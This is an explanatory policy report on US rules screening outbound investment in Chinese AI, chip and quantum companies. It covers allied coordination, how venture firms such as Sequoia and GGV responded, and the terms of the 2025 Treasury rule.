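# US Outbound Investment Rules on Chinese AI and Semiconductors: Allied Coordination and the Signal to Investors

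## Why governments screen investment abroad, and why allies matter

Under outbound investment screening, a government can ban, review or require notice of investments that its own people and firms make abroad. The United States has run such a programme since 2 January 2025. It covers investments in companies in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on chips, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. Americans may not make some of these investments and must report certain others to the Treasury Department. President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and Congress gave it a statutory basis and widened its scope in December 2025. Japan and China were already screening their own firms' foreign investments in the second half of the twentieth century, as Boban (2025) notes in *Outbound Investment Screening in the EU*.

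The effect of the American programme depends a good deal on people it does not bind. Investors in Tokyo, London or Paris can fund the same Chinese companies unless their own governments stop them. Investors anywhere may also take the rules as a warning of stricter ones to come and avoid deals that are still legal.

### The gap between two older tools

The US government already had two ways of keeping sensitive technology from China. Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of particular goods, software and technical knowledge. A US company that wants to ship a controlled chipmaking tool to China, for example, needs a licence, which officials can refuse. Inbound investment screening is done by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, which reviews a small share of foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an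 American business. Neither tool is much use when a California fund buys a tenth of a chip designer in Shanghai, because no controlled item crosses a border and no foreigner is investing in an American business.

*The CCP's Investors* (2024), an investigation of five American venture firms in China by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), describes a similar case. In 2021, Walden International, a California venture firm, invested more than $35 million in SJSemi, a Chinese semiconductor company that the Commerce Department had already put on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to ship controlled items to foreign organisations on that list, but the listing did not stop Americans from buying shares in SJSemi.

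Congress considered closing this gap in 2018, when it strengthened CFIUS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), lawmakers diluted or dropped the proposed outbound provisions, partly under pressure from business, and reformed export controls instead. Under the outbound programme that eventually followed, investors have to work out for themselves whether the rules prohibit a deal, require notice of it or do not apply. Unlike under CFIUS, officials do not review each deal and approve or block it.

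Outbound investment screening targets specific deals rather than all American investment in China. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, the policy analyst Emily Kilcrease (2024) described these as deals through which "critical, non-technical industrial knowhow" may pass to China. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, similarly argues that export controls can stop transfers of American technology, but an active investor can still help a Chinese firm in less tangible ways.

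*The United States Prepares to Screen Outbound Investment*, from CSIS, reports that sceptics fear the new authority duplicates the government's existing export control powers and burdens American technology investors. The duplication objection is strongest for factories and research centres. Boban describes the standard worry about these investments, that a Western company builds a plant in China and then has to share its designs with local partners. Export controls can cover such designs. The objection is much weaker for venture capital, where investors mostly provide advice and introductions along with their money.

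### How venture money reaches a start-up, and what comes with it

Venture capital is finance for young companies that would struggle to get a bank loan. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who commit it to a fund and leave the decisions to the fund's managers, the general partners. The managers buy shares in start-ups over a series of rounds. Angel and seed rounds pay for a small team and a prototype, and later rounds, usually larger, pay for growth. Investors mostly get their return at an exit, when the company lists on a stock exchange or somebody buys it. The limited partners receive the proceeds, less the managers' fees and share of the profit.

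American firms in China often ran two sets of funds, one in dollars and one in renminbi, with the same partners and brand. American money could also reach Chinese funds without an American manager, so a rule that covered only US fund managers would miss it. The House committee reports that US investors were still the largest single source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese arm in 2023. That arm's later legal split from the US business did not stop American institutions from investing in it.

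Managers profit only if the company does well, so they have a strong reason to help it. Biden's order, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), lists the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment as standing, managerial help, networks of investors and recruits, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. According to the House committee, Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the boards of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, and AMEC, which makes chip-etching equipment. Tan has said that AMEC received help with business planning, team building, introductions to new shareholders and developing customers. A partner at GGV Capital, another of the five firms, told the committee that the job made him "a part time therapist" to founders. GGV also ran a financial training programme with Tsinghua University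 for its companies and introduced Chinese internet firms to the United States.

Reputation may matter more than any of this. A start-up with no product is hard to judge, so investors look at who has already invested. Ngor Luong (2024), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites Eeasy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. By investing in it, the American firm Intel Capital raised the company's profile and in effect vetted it for the Chinese state. A state-backed venture fund in Zhuhai then invested as well.

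There is a decent case that investment transfers know-how as well as money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury bases the whole programme on this argument in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), its final rule, stating that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone".

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Much of it comes from venture firms describing their own usefulness in marketing material or interviews, where they have reason to exaggerate. The committee also cites research in which companies with foreign venture backing were more likely to list abroad and to have prestigious lawyers and bankers. Foreign investors may have helped them do so, but they may equally have picked companies that were already likely to. And some of the most valuable knowledge did not come through investors. AMEC's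 founder, Gerald Yin, brought experience from much of a career at Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American makers of chip equipment, and no investment rule would have prevented that move.

The committee found that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies that it linked to the military, to human rights abuses or to Beijing's chip ambitions. But more than $1 billion of that was Sequoia's stake in one company, ByteDance, the parent of TikTok.

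During the rulemaking, one commenter objected that the Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks, which the emergency-powers statute behind the order does not allow. The Treasury answered that giving somebody access to expertise or contacts is not a covered transaction. On that reading, the rule applies to an American chip veteran who invests in a Chinese start-up but not to one who only advises it for a fee, though export controls might still apply. The rule therefore uses ownership as a proxy for the transfer of expertise and contacts. The proxy is imperfect, but it seems reasonable for venture capital, where owning shares gives the adviser a reason to keep advising.

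On balance the case is good for reputation, contacts and management, and fairly thin for technical knowledge.

### What the best-known count can and cannot show

A February 2023 CSET brief by Luong and Emily Weinstein did the most to inform the debate about the scale of American investment in Chinese AI companies. They searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, for investments in these companies between 2015 and 2021. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 percent of the 2,299 deals in the data. The rounds those investors joined raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. About 91 percent of the deals involving American investors were at venture capital stages.

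The $40.2 billion is the total value of the funding rounds, and the brief states that the American portion is unknown. Crunchbase does not record how much each investor puts into a round, as a later note from CSET explains. If an American fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the count includes all $100 million. *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, a Nikkei Asia story republished by the news site KrASIA, wrongly reported that American investors had sent over $40 billion to those 251 companies.

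Rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million, and the rest about $37 million. American investors may attract other investors, as the Eeasy Tech story suggests, or they may prefer companies that are already raising a lot. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason for caution. It also does not measure advice given or engineers recruited.

Some deals are also missing from such databases. The political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2024) points out that PitchBook, a rival source, collects its data by searching the web, so it misses any investment not mentioned in a filing, news article or press release. The CSET data end in 2021, and American investment in China fell steeply after that.

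The count does establish that Americans were a substantial minority in a market that Chinese investors dominated. At least 92 percent of the deals without an American investor involved only Chinese investors. That leaves at most about 150 deals in which investors from other countries took part without an American.

### Backfill

If American investors withdraw their capital, investors from China or third countries can replace it. This replacement is called backfill, and it is the main reason allies matter. In an invented example, suppose a Chinese technology sector raises 100 a year, of which 30 comes from the United States, 20 from US allies and 50 from everyone else. Suppose also that other investors can provide 20 to replace whatever leaves.

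| Invented figures | US withdraws alone | US and allies withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before | 100 | 100 |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 50 |
| Replaced by others | 20 | 20 |
| Raised after | 90 | 70 |
| Loss to the sector | 10 | 30 |

If the United States acts alone, it gives up 30 units of business but deprives the sector of only 10, because replacement money covers the other 20. If the allies also withdraw their own 20, the sector loses all of it, because no replacement money is left.

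These results depend mostly on that last assumption. If other investors instead replace two thirds of the money that leaves, the sector loses about 17 from joint withdrawal, and the allies' contribution shrinks from 20 to under 7. If replacement money is unlimited, the sector loses nothing, whether or not the allies join.

China appears to have little need for American money itself. Chinese households save over 40 percent of their income on average, according to Carnegie China's *How Biden's New Outbound Investment Executive Order Will Impact U.S.-China Relations* (2023). Chinese government guidance funds, which mix public and private money to back favoured industries, have raised about $940 billion, according to CSET's later note. These funds waste a lot of money. Luong cites a finding that many regions set up AI funds with hardly any local AI companies to invest in, and calculates that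 fundraising fell by 35 percent in 2022. Even so, Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies will find the money without American investors, and that what they want from those investors is to be able to say "look, Intel backed me". The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Weekly Reads! Chinese AI Investment, State Dpt Memos, Peter Hessler, Tianjin*, likewise concluded from the CSET brief that American venture dollars were unlikely to decide who leads in AI, though funding and expertise might count for a lot in particular areas.

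A municipal fund in Hefei can replace an American fund's money, but it will struggle to match the American fund's introductions to customers in Europe or its standing with foreign investors. A well-connected fund in London or Tokyo might offer both. If the know-how argument is right, replacement investment from allied countries is therefore the kind that matters, even where the sums are small. But if investors contribute only money, Chinese funds can supply that, and neither the American rules nor allied ones would achieve much.

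### Why an ally might prefer to wait

Luong told the same congressional commission that any action the United States took alone would be weaker than one taken with allies. Allies can see this too, but they may still not act, because the cost of leaving the Chinese market falls on the country whose investors leave, while every country that worries about the Chinese military benefits if it is weaker, including countries that kept investing.

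In a hypothetical case with four allies, each withdrawal costs the ally that makes it 3 in lost returns and gives a security benefit worth 1 to each of the four allies and to the United States. An ally that withdraws alone loses 3 and gains 1. If all four withdraw, each loses 3 and gains 4, so all are better off than if none had withdrawn. But an ally that stays invested while the other three withdraw gains 3 and loses nothing, so each does best when only the others withdraw. The United States gains from every withdrawal at no further cost to itself, so it has good reason to press its allies to withdraw or to offer them something in return.

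Real allies differ from these in ways that mostly make waiting more attractive. Once American funds leave, those that remain face less competition for good deals. Japan and South Korea have a further reason to wait. Yeo and Bauerle Danzman's *Coordinating investment screening across the US, Japan, and Korea trilateral* is a written exchange that followed a September 2024 workshop. In it, Bauerle Danzman judged robust outbound limits unlikely in either country because their firms lack a large home market and have to expand abroad. Neither country's venture capital market is close to the size of America's, so a ban on venture investment would do little economic harm but would also give the government little to restrict. Both governments had gone along more readily with Washington on export controls and inbound review.

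The consultancy Rhodium Group wrote in *An Outbound Investment Screening* (2022), before there was any American rule to follow, that some allies might consider similar steps. Others might think Washington had gone too far and refuse, which would put American companies at a disadvantage. American business groups have raised this concern about disadvantage ever since. The 2025 statute directs the executive branch to encourage other countries to build similar mechanisms.

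An ally with valuable technology of its own may have less reason to free-ride. It may want to stop that technology from leaking whatever the United States does, and its own benefit from screening can be enough to justify the policy. This also makes American influence harder to detect, since the ally might have acted anyway.

### Telling a signal from a coincidence

A rule has a signalling effect when investors or other governments infer from it what the issuing government intends, and change their behaviour in ways the rule does not require. Governments and investors can respond differently. For example, an allied parliament might pass no similar law while the country's venture funds drop their Chinese deals, perhaps because their limited partners are American.

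Evidence that the American rule influenced another government would include a binding duty on that government's own investors, such as a ban, a review or at least a reporting requirement. Communiqués are weaker evidence because they don't bind investors. The date of a law matters, and so does its content, since a law that copies American definitions is stronger evidence than one that only covers the same general subject. Official papers that give the American rule as a reason would also help, as would signs that the government had no such plans before. A government that studied the question for years and then declined to act would be evidence against the influence.

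The order could have a chilling effect, leading investors to avoid deals that remain legal. Luong thought this likely enough to warn that the order's impact might extend beyond its narrow scope. Deals that nobody makes leave no record, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. The best period to study runs from August 2023, when Biden signed the order, to January 2025, when the first bans took effect. If American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies fell in those months, while Europeans and Asians kept investing in the same companies and Americans kept investing in other Chinese industries, the announcement is a plausible cause. If all of this investment fell together, a more likely cause is the Chinese economy, or Beijing's raids on foreign firms and its wider counter-espionage law, which were frightening investors in the same period. However, a chilling effect broad enough to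 reach every Chinese industry would look much the same as a general retreat from China for other reasons, and only investors' own testimony could distinguish the two.

Any such comparison also has the weakness that Bauerle Danzman found in the databases, which is that they depend on deals being announced. A fund under scrutiny from a congressional committee has less reason to announce its deals, so part of any measured fall could reflect fewer announcements rather than less investment.

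## The August 2023 order and what investors did before it took effect

### From a stalled bill to an executive order

After dropping outbound screening in 2018, Congress returned to it in 2021 with the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act. The bill would have had a committee of government departments review American investments in China case by case, much as CFIUS does for inbound investments. The House of Representatives passed it on 4 February 2022 as part of a larger package, according to the law firm Wiley's *America COMPETES Act Would Stand Up a Committee* (2022). The US-China Business Council opposed the bill in *USCBC Views on the Make It in America Act*, partly because of its likely effect on American jobs.

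Two senators, the Democrat Bob Casey and the Republican John Cornyn, then tried and failed to get the proposal into the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. *Outbound Investment Screening Waits in the Wings* (Manak, 2022) explains that Congress kept only a condition that companies taking the subsidies may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China, with exceptions for older types of chip. The Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix were already hinting that this condition had made them rethink their Chinese investments.

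Casey and Cornyn then proposed a weaker bill that would only have required investors to notify the government. Reuters reported that on 25 July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators later left it out of the final act.

By then President Biden had issued his own order, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a response to the activity in Congress. According to the law firm Freshfields' *President Biden Issues Outbound Investment Restrictions Executive Order* (2023), the administration had discussed such an order in public for more than a year, and observers had expected it as early as the summer of 2022. Officials had reportedly argued over whether to ban some investments or only require reports.

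This history complicates any test of what the order did, because an investor who followed Washington closely would have known from early 2022 that some restriction was likely. The order of 9 August 2023 made a rule nearly certain and outlined what it would cover.

### What Treasury had to do, and what the order said about allies

Executive Order 14105 leaves the details to Treasury regulations. These must ban deals that pose a "particularly acute" threat to national security and require notice of others that may contribute to the threat. The order sets no deadline for the regulations. It allows the Treasury to force the sale of an investment only if the investment is prohibited and was made after the regulations took effect.

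On the day Biden signed the order, the Treasury published an advance notice, an early outline of a rule that invites comments. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* counted more than eighty substantial questions in it. Freshfields expected the outlined rule to nearly shut down American investment in Chinese chip-design software, chipmaking equipment, advanced chip production and quantum computers, but found the AI part surprisingly mild. The Treasury was considering a ban only on investments in AI software for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and had not decided whether the software had to be used exclusively or just primarily for those purposes.

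The order says little about allies. It directs the Treasury, together with the State and Commerce Departments, to engage them "regarding the national security risks posed by countries of concern" that advance these technologies, but does not require officials to ask for matching restrictions. The Treasury said in its fact sheet, quoted by Freshfields, that its plans "reflect discussions with the G7 and other ally and partner engagements". It also expected more talks with foreign partners while it worked on the rule (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2023).

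Freshfields thought the administration had probably kept the programme narrow partly to make it easier for other countries to copy. Rhodium was less hopeful, describing the talks with G7 partners as tense and reporting stiff resistance among EU member states to the EU's own early discussions. The American rule was still a draft in August 2023, and Rhodium suspected that its many open questions would affect how partners thought about their own policies.

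The order bound no investor until the final rule took effect on 2 January 2025, almost seventeen months later, so Americans could still legally make deals that the rule would later ban. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that once the rule was in force, the Treasury might request information about deals that investors had completed or agreed after 9 August 2023. Another firm, Pillsbury (2023), confirmed that the order was otherwise not retroactive. *The United States Establishes the Foundation for a New Outbound Investment Regime*, from the law firm Dechert, nevertheless told clients that the government was "already seeking to shape behavior", and that investors' reputations could suffer if their answers to the Treasury became public.

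### When a legal deal stops being worth making

A hypothetical example shows how a rule that does not yet exist can stop a deal. Suppose an American fund can invest $10 million in a Chinese chip start-up and expects to get back $30 million on average if no rule ever affects the investment. A start-up elsewhere with similar risk would return $25 million on average, so the Chinese deal is better by $5 million.

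Now suppose a rule may arrive before the fund sells its shares, and that it would do two kinds of damage:

- **Follow-on money.** The fund could not join the company's next funding round. New investors would notice that an existing backer was missing and offer a lower price. Say this costs the fund $4 million.
- **The exit.** American companies could no longer buy the start-up, and fewer bidders usually means a lower price. A stock market listing would still be possible, since the Treasury planned to exempt publicly traded shares, so the exit narrows but does not close. Say this costs $6 million.

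If *p* is the probability of the rule, the fund now expects $30 million minus *p* times $10 million. That beats the alternative only if *p* is below 50 percent. In general, the break-even probability is (*V* − *A*) / *L*, where *V* is the expected return without the rule, *A* is the return on the alternative and *L* is the loss the rule would cause.

| Invented case | *V* | *A* | *L* | Break-even probability |
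|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of damage | $30m | $25m | $10m | 50% |
| Narrower exit only | $30m | $25m | $6m | 83% |
| No follow-on money only | $30m | $25m | $4m | None: the deal is worth making even if the rule is certain |
| Forced sale at $5m | $30m | $25m | $25m | 20% |
| Both kinds of damage, plus a $3m cost of scrutiny | $27m | $25m | $10m | 20% |
| Both kinds of damage, weaker start-up | $26m | $25m | $10m | 10% |

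The threat of a forced sale would be a strong deterrent, but the order ruled out forced sales for deals made before the regulations took effect. The fund bears the cost of scrutiny, which covers lawyers, questions from Congress and annoyed pension funds, whether or not the rule ever takes effect. In the example, a $3 million scrutiny cost discourages the deal as much as the threat of a forced sale.

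Investors drop the deals with the lowest expected returns first. A fund that expects $26 million from a deal drops it once the chance of the rule reaches 10 percent, and a fund that expects $24 million prefers the alternative even if there is no chance of a rule. A slowing Chinese economy lowers expected returns, which deters investors directly and also makes them more sensitive to American rules. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a fall in investment is due to the slowdown and how much is due to the rules.

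The announcement matters only if it changes the fund's estimates. If the fund thought the rule 40 percent likely in July 2023 and 60 percent likely in August, the order stopped the deal, but if it had already settled on 60 percent in 2022, it had ruled out the deal before Biden signed anything. For some commercial AI companies, the estimate may well have fallen on 9 August, because the Treasury's outline was milder than investors had feared. Freshfields wrote that many were "breathing a sigh of relief".

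Rhodium noted that the Treasury had not decided how to treat follow-on investments when the original investment predated the rule. Freshfields warned that a fund might have to decline a later payment if it could do so without penalty. Freshfields also found the outline unclear on whether the rule could prohibit a deal that investors had signed but not closed.

Freshfields also expected that having to notify the government of investments in ordinary chips might chill investment across the Chinese semiconductor industry. Notification subjects an investment to scrutiny without banning it. In *Biden signs new order limiting US investing in Chinese chips, AI*, Young predicted that many Americans would avoid whole sectors for fear of getting into trouble. These forecasts came within days of the order.

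### Sequoia moved first

Sequoia Capital, an early investor in Apple and Google, opened its Chinese business in 2005. On 6 June 2023, it announced that it would split into three independent firms: one for the United States and Europe, one for China (HongShan) and one for India and Southeast Asia (Peak XV Partners). The order came two months later, so it cannot have caused the split, but Sequoia might have acted because it expected one.

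Sequoia's leaders gave other reasons. Peak XV Partners (2023) cited "brand confusion and portfolio conflict", meaning that Sequoia's regional businesses had grown large enough to back companies that competed with each other. *Sequoia shifts to independent partnerships, separate brands* (Burroughs, 2023) describes a note to limited partners in which the three leaders added that running a decentralised global business had become too complex and that shared back-office functions had become a hindrance.

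In Morningstar's *Sequoia Capital's rupture from its China and India businesses*, a writer for the data company PitchBook reported that many observers doubted brand confusion was the main reason for the split, and called US-China tension an obvious catalyst. According to Bloomberg's *Sequoia's split sends warning to US companies doing business in China* (2023), the separation might shield Sequoia from pending regulation.

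Sequoia's separation from its Indian business gives some support to its account. American rules on Chinese technology gave it no reason for that split, while brand confusion and conflicts between portfolios would apply to India as much as to China.

Sequoia's screening of new investments is better evidence of a response to Washington. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote in a letter to Sequoia dated 18 October 2023 that the firm began in the summer of 2022 to screen all its affiliated funds' new investments in Chinese quantum computing, semiconductor and aerospace companies. Brand confusion cannot explain the choice of those fields. But the screening began a year before the order, left out AI, and apparently required no change to the Chinese arm's dealings with companies it already owned shares in.

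The Chinese arm was also making far fewer investments by then. Quartz counted 62 deals in the year to June 2023, down from 177 the year before. Those figures cover every industry, and the market was weak, so screening can explain only part of the fall.

The split did cut links within Sequoia. Until then, about 20 percent of the managers' share of profit on each deal had gone to the top of the Sequoia group, and a compliance office in California had reviewed every investment. Both arrangements were to end by March 2024. The committee thought this would probably reduce the flow of American expertise to Chinese companies. It also pointed out that HongShan, as an independent foreign firm, could drop the screening and make investments that a forthcoming American rule might have blocked had it remained part of Sequoia. Investment in Chinese chips could therefore increase even after such a legal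 separation.

### GGV and the House committee's letters

GGV Capital announced its own split on 21 September 2023, six weeks after the order. This timing makes GGV the best candidate for a firm that reacted to the order's announcement, but it had also received a letter from the House committee about nine weeks before announcing the split.

The committee had written on 18 July to GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International about their investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023). Its October letter to Sequoia asked for the name of every such company that Sequoia or its Chinese arm had backed since 2010, the date and size of each investment, any advice that came with it, and the names of the American limited partners. The Treasury, by contrast, had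 reserved the right to ask only about deals from August 2023 onwards.

For a venture firm, an inquiry like this creates the cost of scrutiny described in the invented example, for old deals as well as new ones. The resulting report, in February 2024, named companies and the firms that had funded them. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) then recommended restricting investment in companies that the US government had sanctioned or flagged for ties to the Chinese military, forced labour or genocide. It also recommended extending the order's restrictions to more technologies. A firm under investigation therefore had good reason to expect tougher rules than the Treasury's.

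GGV did not blame the order or the House Select Committee on the CCP for its split. *Tech war* (Jiang, 2023) quotes the firm's statement that "the operating environment has become highly complex". GGV told the committee that it had begun to change its approach to China in 2018, although one of its managing partners had also described it that year as "one fund" across the US and China. The committee pointed out that the split came soon after its inquiry began.

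GGV also had a commercial reason to split. It was trying to raise $2.5 billion for new funds, and dollar fundraising for China had collapsed, according to Wu and Liu (2023), in *US venture firm GGV Capital to separate China business amid geopolitical tension*. They quote James Huang, the founder of another China-focused venture firm, who thought two separate firms could attract both the investors who still wanted to invest in China and those who had become cautious about it.

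Sequoia announced its split four months before it received its letter, so the letter did not cause the split. Four firms got letters in July and all of them faced the same order, but the committee's February report describes only GGV as splitting. Neither the order nor a letter was therefore enough by itself to make a firm split within those months.

Beijing was also putting pressure on these firms. One told the committee that its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information about its funds. Another reported that the Chinese authorities were "actively pressuring" venture firms not to cooperate, and that shortly before the inquiry they had barred one of its senior employees from leaving the country. If one government demands a firm's records and another may punish its staff for handing them over, the firm has a strong reason to separate its two businesses, regardless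 of the investment rules. The committee did not name the firms, so it is unclear whether GGV faced this pressure.

GGV probably split because of some mixture of the inquiry, the order and the trouble with fundraising. The order may have determined the timing, but nothing GGV said publicly shows that it did. The separation took effect on 29 March 2024. The Asian half, now called Granite Asia, still lists China among the places where it invests, according to GGV Capital.

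### What firms said about the order itself

DCM Ventures, which has offices in Silicon Valley, Beijing and Tokyo, more directly attributed a change to the order. After Biden signed it, and more than a year before any rule bound the firm, DCM told The China Project (*Chinese tech will lose more than money*) that the order "will certainly change the manner and structure" of its investments in AI.

DCM's statement is still weaker evidence of a signalling effect than it looks. DCM was talking about the future and did not say it would stop investing. It may have meant only that it would comply once the rule took effect, in which case there was no signalling effect. A firm that changes the structure of its investments may also be looking for a legal way to keep investing.

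Other firms had less to change. DCVC, an unrelated Californian firm with a similar name, told The China Project that it did not invest in start-ups with Chinese connections and that its partners were proud to have helped shape the ban. Gary Rieschel, the founding managing partner of Qiming, a Shanghai venture firm, thought the concerns about technology transfer behind the order had little to do with a Chinese firm whose portfolio companies were all Chinese.

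In the same month, the German investor Bertelsmann announced that it would put $700 million into Chinese start-ups. This is consistent with allied investors replacing American ones, but it is only one announcement, and Bertelsmann may have planned the investment long before the order.

### Pressure from limited partners

A venture fund can invest only what its limited partners commit, and a limited partner such as a large pension fund has much less to gain from Chinese start-ups than the venture manager does. One investor told The China Project that a typical American pension fund or endowment puts 1 to 2 percent of its money into venture capital. Suppose a $100 billion pension fund puts 1 percent into venture capital and a tenth of that, or $100 million, into China. If the Chinese investments return 20 percentage points more than the alternative, the pension fund gains an extra $20 million,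 or 0.02 percent of its assets. Its trustees might reasonably decide that this isn't worth facing hostile questions from Congress.

Some American institutions seem to have reasoned this way, but most of their retreat began before the order. In June 2023 the PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao told the South China Morning Post that some of the largest limited partners, such as pension funds, had already scaled back in China. According to the House committee's letter to Sequoia, 60 to 70 percent of the limited partners in the firm's Chinese arm were American for most of its existence, but only around 50 percent were by October 2023. The letter gives no date for the start of the fall. Rhodium found that larger venture firms with reputations to protect had already stopped making new investments in China by the time of the order, when American venture investment there had fallen to a ten-year low. The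 firms that remained increasingly avoided chips and quantum computing.

Just after the order, Young wrote that American institutions were avoiding China-focused funds, including those run by Chinese managers such as Hillhouse Capital, because of what Washington might do next. This is a chilling effect, but the institutions were reacting to years of American measures, including the blacklisting of Chinese companies such as SenseTime, whose shares Americans could no longer buy.

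The order gave limited partners a new worry because the Treasury planned to exempt small passive stakes in funds but had not said how small they had to be. Freshfields suggested that Americans investing in foreign funds consider asking for a clause that would excuse them from Chinese deals that might break the future rule. A limited partner with such a clause could stay in the fund while keeping its money out of a Chinese chip company, and neither decision would be announced publicly.

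Investors had other reasons to stay away throughout this period. *Venture capital continued its slump in 2024* (Gordon, 2025) reports that PitchBook's analysts blamed the 2024 fall in Chinese deals on the struggling economy as well as on tension with Washington, which had "curtailed activity by U.S.-headquartered firms". Confidence also had not recovered from Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies in 2021 and 2022.

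## The 2025 US rule and its exception for allied countries

The Treasury issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, answering several questions investors had had since Biden's order. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025 as Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In outline, it applies when a US person makes or directs a covered transaction with a covered foreign person (Cleary Gottlieb, *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025*, 2024).

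### Who has to comply

The rule imposes duties only on US persons, but it defines the term broadly enough to include a German engineer working in Boston and an American working for a bank in Frankfurt.

The rule also requires the American parent of a foreign business to take "all reasonable steps" to stop that business from making prohibited investments, and to report its notifiable ones. A majority owner counts as a parent. So does a fund's general partner or investment adviser, even if it has put almost no money into the fund. A Californian venture firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by making its Chinese investments through a Cayman Islands fund that it manages.

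Americans who are officers, directors or executives of foreign companies may not "knowingly direct" a deal that the rule would prohibit for an American. If they recuse themselves by taking no part in the approval, paperwork or negotiations, their foreign colleagues can go ahead with the deal. A split like Sequoia's takes the Chinese firm out of its former parent's control, but any American executives who stay at the Chinese firm still have to recuse themselves from such deals.

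### Which deals count

The rule covers purchases of shares, convertible debt, and loans that come with a share of profits or a board seat. It also covers joint ventures, new operations in China, and limited partners' stakes in some foreign funds. It applies to direct investments of any size.

The company on the other side of the deal must be Chinese and work on a listed technology. It counts as Chinese if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it, wherever it is. A company of any nationality also counts if it has a stake in such a business and that business accounts for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

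| Area | Prohibited if the company... | Notifiable if the company... |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | designs chips at or above the performance level in US export controls on advanced chips | designs any other integrated circuit |
| Chip manufacturing | makes logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips | makes any other integrated circuit |
| Packaging | uses advanced methods, such as stacking chips | packages chips in any other way |
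| Tools | makes chip-design software or equipment for mass-producing chips | – |
| AI, by purpose | develops AI only for military, state intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use | designs AI that can serve those uses among others, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots |
| AI, by training | trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | trains a model with more than 10²³ operations |

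The ban covers almost all quantum investments. It also covers deals that would otherwise only have to be reported to the government if the company is on certain US government blacklists, including the Entity List. Americans could therefore no longer make an investment like Walden's 2021 stake in SJSemi.

The AI thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Here are three invented models:

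- A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations. An American who invests in its developer must notify the Treasury.
- With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is fifty times as much but still only notifiable.
- With 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it is 1.8 × 10²⁵, and Americans may not invest.

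The rule restricts investment in AI much less than investment in chips. Investors must at least notify the U.S. Department of the Treasury when they invest in any Chinese company that designs, makes or packages integrated circuits. The rule doesn't cover a Chinese AI company with ordinary commercial products if its models were trained with fewer than 10²³ operations. The Treasury left out AI meant only for civilian uses to limit the burden on investors. A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, though, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The replacement rule proposed in October 2026 would drop the tiers for AI and ban investment in companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026).

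### What an investor has to know, and when

An American investor breaks the rule only if they know the facts that make the deal a covered one. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that those facts exist, as well as anything the investor would have learned from "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". An investor who never asks what a start-up's chips are for can therefore still be liable.

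The Treasury considers the questions an investor asked, the written assurances it sought from the company, and its use of public and commercial databases when judging whether its inquiry was adequate. Evasive answers count as warning signs. Cleary Gottlieb still found it unclear how much checking would be enough in a given case. That uncertainty could deter investors from legal deals, especially where a Chinese company won't discuss its customers or training runs.

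For a notifiable deal, the investor files a report within 30 days after completion. The report covers the price, the reasons for the deal, any board seats and the company's known customers. The investor may receive only an automatic receipt in response. Anyone who learns only after completion that a deal was prohibited or notifiable has 30 days from then to report it.

### Exceptions and penalties

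Americans may still buy publicly traded shares, including those of Chinese chipmakers, directly or through mutual funds. They may also buy out all the Chinese owners of a business, so long as it no longer counts as a covered foreign person afterwards. The Treasury made these exceptions because it was targeting investment that comes with help and prestige. An investor in listed shares therefore loses the exception by gaining rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. The right to nominate directors is enough to disqualify the investor, even where Chinese law gives that right to anyone with 3 percent of the shares.

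The rule exempts a limited partner's investment in a fund if the partner commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund first promises in a binding contract not to use the partner's money for covered deals. Institutional investors had asked for a more generous limit based on their share of the fund. The Treasury refused, arguing that a Chinese company could exploit its connection with a well-known American institution even if the institution stayed passive.

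The final rule also exempts money that investors had committed to funds before 2 January 2025. The June 2024 draft would have exempted only commitments made before 9 August 2023, the date of Biden's order. A pension fund that stayed out of Chinese funds between those dates for fear of a retroactive ban was therefore avoiding commitments that the final rule allowed. The rule does apply to deals that investors had already signed directly with Chinese companies if those deals closed after 2 January 2025, and it has no general exception for follow-on investments.

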